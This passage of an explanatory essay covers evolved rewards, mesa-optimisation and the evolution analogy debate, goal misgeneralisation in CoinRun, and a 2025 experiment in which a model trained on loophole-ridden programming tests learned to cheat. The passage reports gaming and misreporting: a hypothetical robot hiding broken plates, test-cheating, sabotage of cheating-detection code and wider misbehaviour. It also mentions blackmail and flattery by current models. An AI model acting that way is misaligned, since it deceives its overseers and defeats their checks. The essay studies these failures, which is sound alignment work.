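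More recent work searches for an agent's learning rule instead of only its reward. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a learning rule discovered automatically from the experience of a population of agents in many environments. It beat existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and did well on other benchmarks that were not used to discover it. They improved the rule with gradients rather than by mutation and selection, but as in evolutionary search, an outer process scores learners by how well they end up performing.

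Other researchers want rewards that work without any task. A curiosity reward, for example, rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some progress towards such rewards that work across environments, but also finds that each fails in characteristic ways. For example, an agent that seeks the unpredictable may watch random noise indefinitely. The paper suggests combining rewards whose weaknesses differ, and giving artificial environments some of the constraints that organisms face, such as limited energy.

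### Someone still has to define fitness

Evolving a reward moves the designer's choice up one level. To rank rewards, the search needs a fitness function for the agents they produce. If the designer evolves that function too, something has to rank the fitness functions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) makes this explicit. Its learned reward can depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life, but the search judges it by the lifetime return,

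G = Σ γᵗ rₜ₊₁,

where rₜ₊₁ is the reward that the designer's task pays after step t, and γ determines how much later rewards count.

Biological evolution seems to escape this regress. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that engineers supply the reward in artificial intelligence, while animals' motivation ultimately comes from evolution. Nobody had to write a fitness function for animals, because those that reproduced more left more descendants, but nobody chose the result either. A designer who copies this arrangement in a simulation still sets the rules that determine which agents survive. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach. It defines a reward as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, and shows that a simulation can have a fixed reward that always meets this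 condition. Fitness there means surviving and passing on genes, which is rarely what an engineer wants from a robot.

The extra level does make the designer's job easier in one respect. Fitness can be measured rarely, after a long delay, and without showing which actions were good, because the evolved reward guides single actions. For a household robot, the fitness measure could be the owner's rating at the end of a year. However, errors in the rating still affect which rewards the search selects. If owners rate a robot higher when they don't find the plates it broke, the search will eventually favor rewards that train robots to hide them.

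### Objectives that nobody wrote

In the optimal reward problem, the reward is an explicit function that the designer can read. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a case where no such function is available. A training process selects a neural network for its behaviour, and the network happens to search for good actions itself, using an objective encoded in its weights. The paper calls this network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The criterion that training uses is the base objective, which in an evolutionary search is the fitness function.

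The argument applies only to networks that search internally, and many don't. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for ways to do so. They leave open how often training produces networks that search. For a network that does, the argument has three premises.

**Selection depends only on behaviour in training.** Let θ be the network's weights, π_θ its policy, O_base the base objective and O_mesa the mesa-objective. If the network is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective, training solves

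θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

O_mesa affects the outcome only through the policy. Two networks that act alike throughout training get the same score, whatever they are aiming at.

**Several objectives can produce the same behaviour.** Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically there. If every door is also at the end of a corridor, the agent could be seeking any one of these three features or any combination of them, so seven objectives would explain its behaviour.

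**The objectives lead to different behavior in new conditions.** In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, one agent walks to the door and the other to the chair. Both still navigate well, so the agent with the wrong objective efficiently reaches the wrong place. This is worse than an ordinary failure, in which a confused agent just wanders.

The second and third premises hold even for systems without objectives. In the earlier grid example, many tables of moves produced the same route because they differed only on squares the agent never visited. If the agent starts on one of those squares, the tables no longer produce the same route. If a system has an internal objective, its new behaviour will be organised around that objective.

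More data doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that the designers care about the lamp, but selection on actions doesn't use this information.

### Why the wrong objective might win

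These premises show only that a network could acquire the wrong objective, but Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect it. Many objectives fit the training data, but few match the base objective in every situation. Some of the wrong ones will be simpler than the base objective, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Wrong objectives can also save computation. For example, an agent that values food directly doesn't have to work out why food matters before each meal.

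The argument from numbers is the weakest of the three, because training isn't equally likely to produce each of the seven objectives that fit the mazes. If the network already recognises doors and doors are the most prominent thing in view, it may learn to seek doors nearly every time. The other two reasons depend on facts about particular networks, and could favour the intended objective as easily as a substitute.

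Designers can also add training cases in which different objectives produce different scores. Suppose that one maze in 50 has a blue door and a red chair. The agent that seeks red things then succeeds in 98% of mazes, so selection can favor the agent that seeks doors. But if the evaluator tests each candidate on only 90 mazes, there is a 16% chance that none of them has a blue door and both agents get a perfect score. The designer also has to anticipate that an agent might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

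### Human evolution as an example

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with humans. To a first approximation, natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes. It produced people who care about food, friends, sex and avoiding pain, and who hardly care how common their genes are. These concerns led to children in ancestral conditions, but with modern contraception they often don't, and many people choose not to have children.

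Hubinger and colleagues also explain why evolution would have struggled to make humans want to spread their genes. Early humans didn't know that genes existed and had no way to find out, so this desire would have required an inborn model of DNA. They would also have had to work out how each action affected reproduction. A child would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues add that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen.

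The human case seems to belong mainly with the optimal reward problem. Genes build a brain that learns, including the circuits that make sugar pleasant and injury painful, and the person acquires plans, opinions and most of the rest during life. Similarly, in the experiment with the boxes, the outer search chose a reward and each agent then learned from scratch. On this view, a person who enjoys sex and uses contraception resembles an agent that opens empty boxes, because each learned from a reward that was useful in the conditions that shaped it.

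### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, bases his criticism on this difference. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly grow far beyond what its training had controlled, as human abilities did after culture took off. Pope objects to that prediction and to treating human values as evidence that AI systems will acquire the wrong values.

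His main point is that every person starts learning afresh, so people today were not trained in an ancestral environment and then deployed in a modern one. Ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data, and it is unsurprising that they turned out differently. A neural network that we train and then deploy, by contrast, is a single system that meets new inputs.

The two levels also did very different amounts of optimisation. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second performs about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Nearly everything the brain learns is lost when the animal dies. To reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible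 developer would do this, partly because it would be a wasteful way to build a capable system.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the analogy. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and none of what an animal learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. Barnett et al. consider a person's upbringing a better comparison. For example, someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably come to agree.

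### How strong are the replies?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Pope's claim that we have no reason to cite evolution at all once we understand why something happened in human evolution and see that the same mechanism is absent from AI development. He replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, and that nobody applies it elsewhere. In a comment on the response, Pope explained that he had two uses of evolution in mind. One was inferring a sharp left turn in AI from the human one, and the other was still treating evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. This narrows the dispute, but the second use still covers the question of values.

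A stronger reply is that genomes don't appear in any of the three premises. Control over every weight lets training change a network in great detail, but the training data still determines which changes count as improvements. If all the doors are red, gradient descent has no more basis than natural selection for favoring an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. Likewise, in the example of lending at interest, the upbringing reliably produces the judgement it teaches but may not determine what the person will think of a late-payment fee.

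The evolution strategies described earlier perturb every weight of a network and keep nothing like a genome, so they fall on the same side of Pope's distinction as gradient descent, even though they use only scores. His objection therefore depends on whether the outer process varies a learning process or the finished policy, not on whether that outer process is evolutionary. The objection applies to natural selection and to searches for rewards and learning rules, but it doesn't rule out failures in a policy trained directly on ambiguous data.

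Some of the differences between natural selection and AI training point towards danger. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. AI systems learn from synthetic problems and human text, and have never had to find mates and allies in a band of hunter-gatherers. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to expect AI values to be less like ours. Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same training data, pointing out that even the bad behaviour of current models, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human.

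Other critics accept the comparison but dispute the outcome. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, argues that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's own measure because it enormously increased our numbers. Cannell adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct ones. This fairly corrects the claim that evolution failed. However, a substitute objective can serve the original one for a long time and then stop, and human civilisation is too recent to rule that out. We also have only one technological species to examine, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence about what usually happens.

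*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to a breeder choosing animals for a particular trait, rather than to natural selection. Like a developer, the breeder has a purpose and can change course after seeing an unwanted result. But the breeder still judges animals by what they do in the kennel, and they may behave differently in new conditions.

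Human evolution therefore supports the claim that selecting for one thing can produce capable agents that want another. It provides almost no information about how often gradient training will do this, and experiments on trained networks are better evidence on that question.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in video games and called it goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. In one game, CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, agents often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this much rarer.

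In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to pick them up. When there were plenty of keys and few chests, the agents collected far more keys than they could use.

These results confirm that a correct reward isn't enough, because CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. They don't confirm what Hubinger and colleagues argue about internal search. An agent could run past the coin because its goal is to reach the end of the level, or because it has learned to move right and jump over whatever is in the way. Its behaviour in the game doesn't show which explanation is right, but the difference would matter in an environment where reaching the end required a detour to the left.

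### Learning from a reward with loopholes

A network trained on a faulty reward can learn more than how to exploit the fault. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks whose tests had such loopholes. At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, went along with malicious requests, and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

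The wording of the training prompt changed this result. When the prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model was rewarded for much the same actions in both cases but learned different things from them. This directly supports the premise that behaviour in training doesn't determine what a system has learned. It also shows that designers can influence the outcome by means other than the reward.

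The researchers made cheating more likely by supplying the documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. The wider effects probably depend on pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of text about people who cheat may associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, whereas a small network trained only on CoinRun has no such associations.

### Reading a program and testing a network

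A faulty fitness function also produced the incomplete transaction scheduler, but the fault affected only the code. A designer who finds the exploit can delete the program and its descendants, repair the evaluator and run the search again. The search altered only the programs, so the language model that proposed them still has the same weights. When reinforcement learning rewards the same exploit, it changes the weights, and the model learns the exploit along with whatever else it inferred from the reward.

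A designer can also read a program to answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. If the maze agent were a program, the designer could check whether it had a line that tests for a door or one that tests for the colour red, without building a maze with a blue door. Similarly, an evolved reward shows the thirst penalty in a table of four numbers, so a reader can ask in advance what an agent would do if water were harmful.

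With a network, the designer mostly has to imagine the blue door and test it. Methods for finding out what a network represents internally give partial answers, and no one can yet use them to read a large model's objective the way one reads a line of code.

Readability has limits. The KV cache exploit consisted of five missing characters, and nobody noticed it until the score looked suspicious. Lion is easy to understand partly because Chen and colleagues simplified it by hand after the search. An agent scaffold can be clear while the language model it calls remains opaque. Similarly, Eureka's reward functions are short pieces of code that an engineer can check line by line, but a neural network trained with them controls the robot, and reading the reward doesn't reveal what the network learned to pursue.
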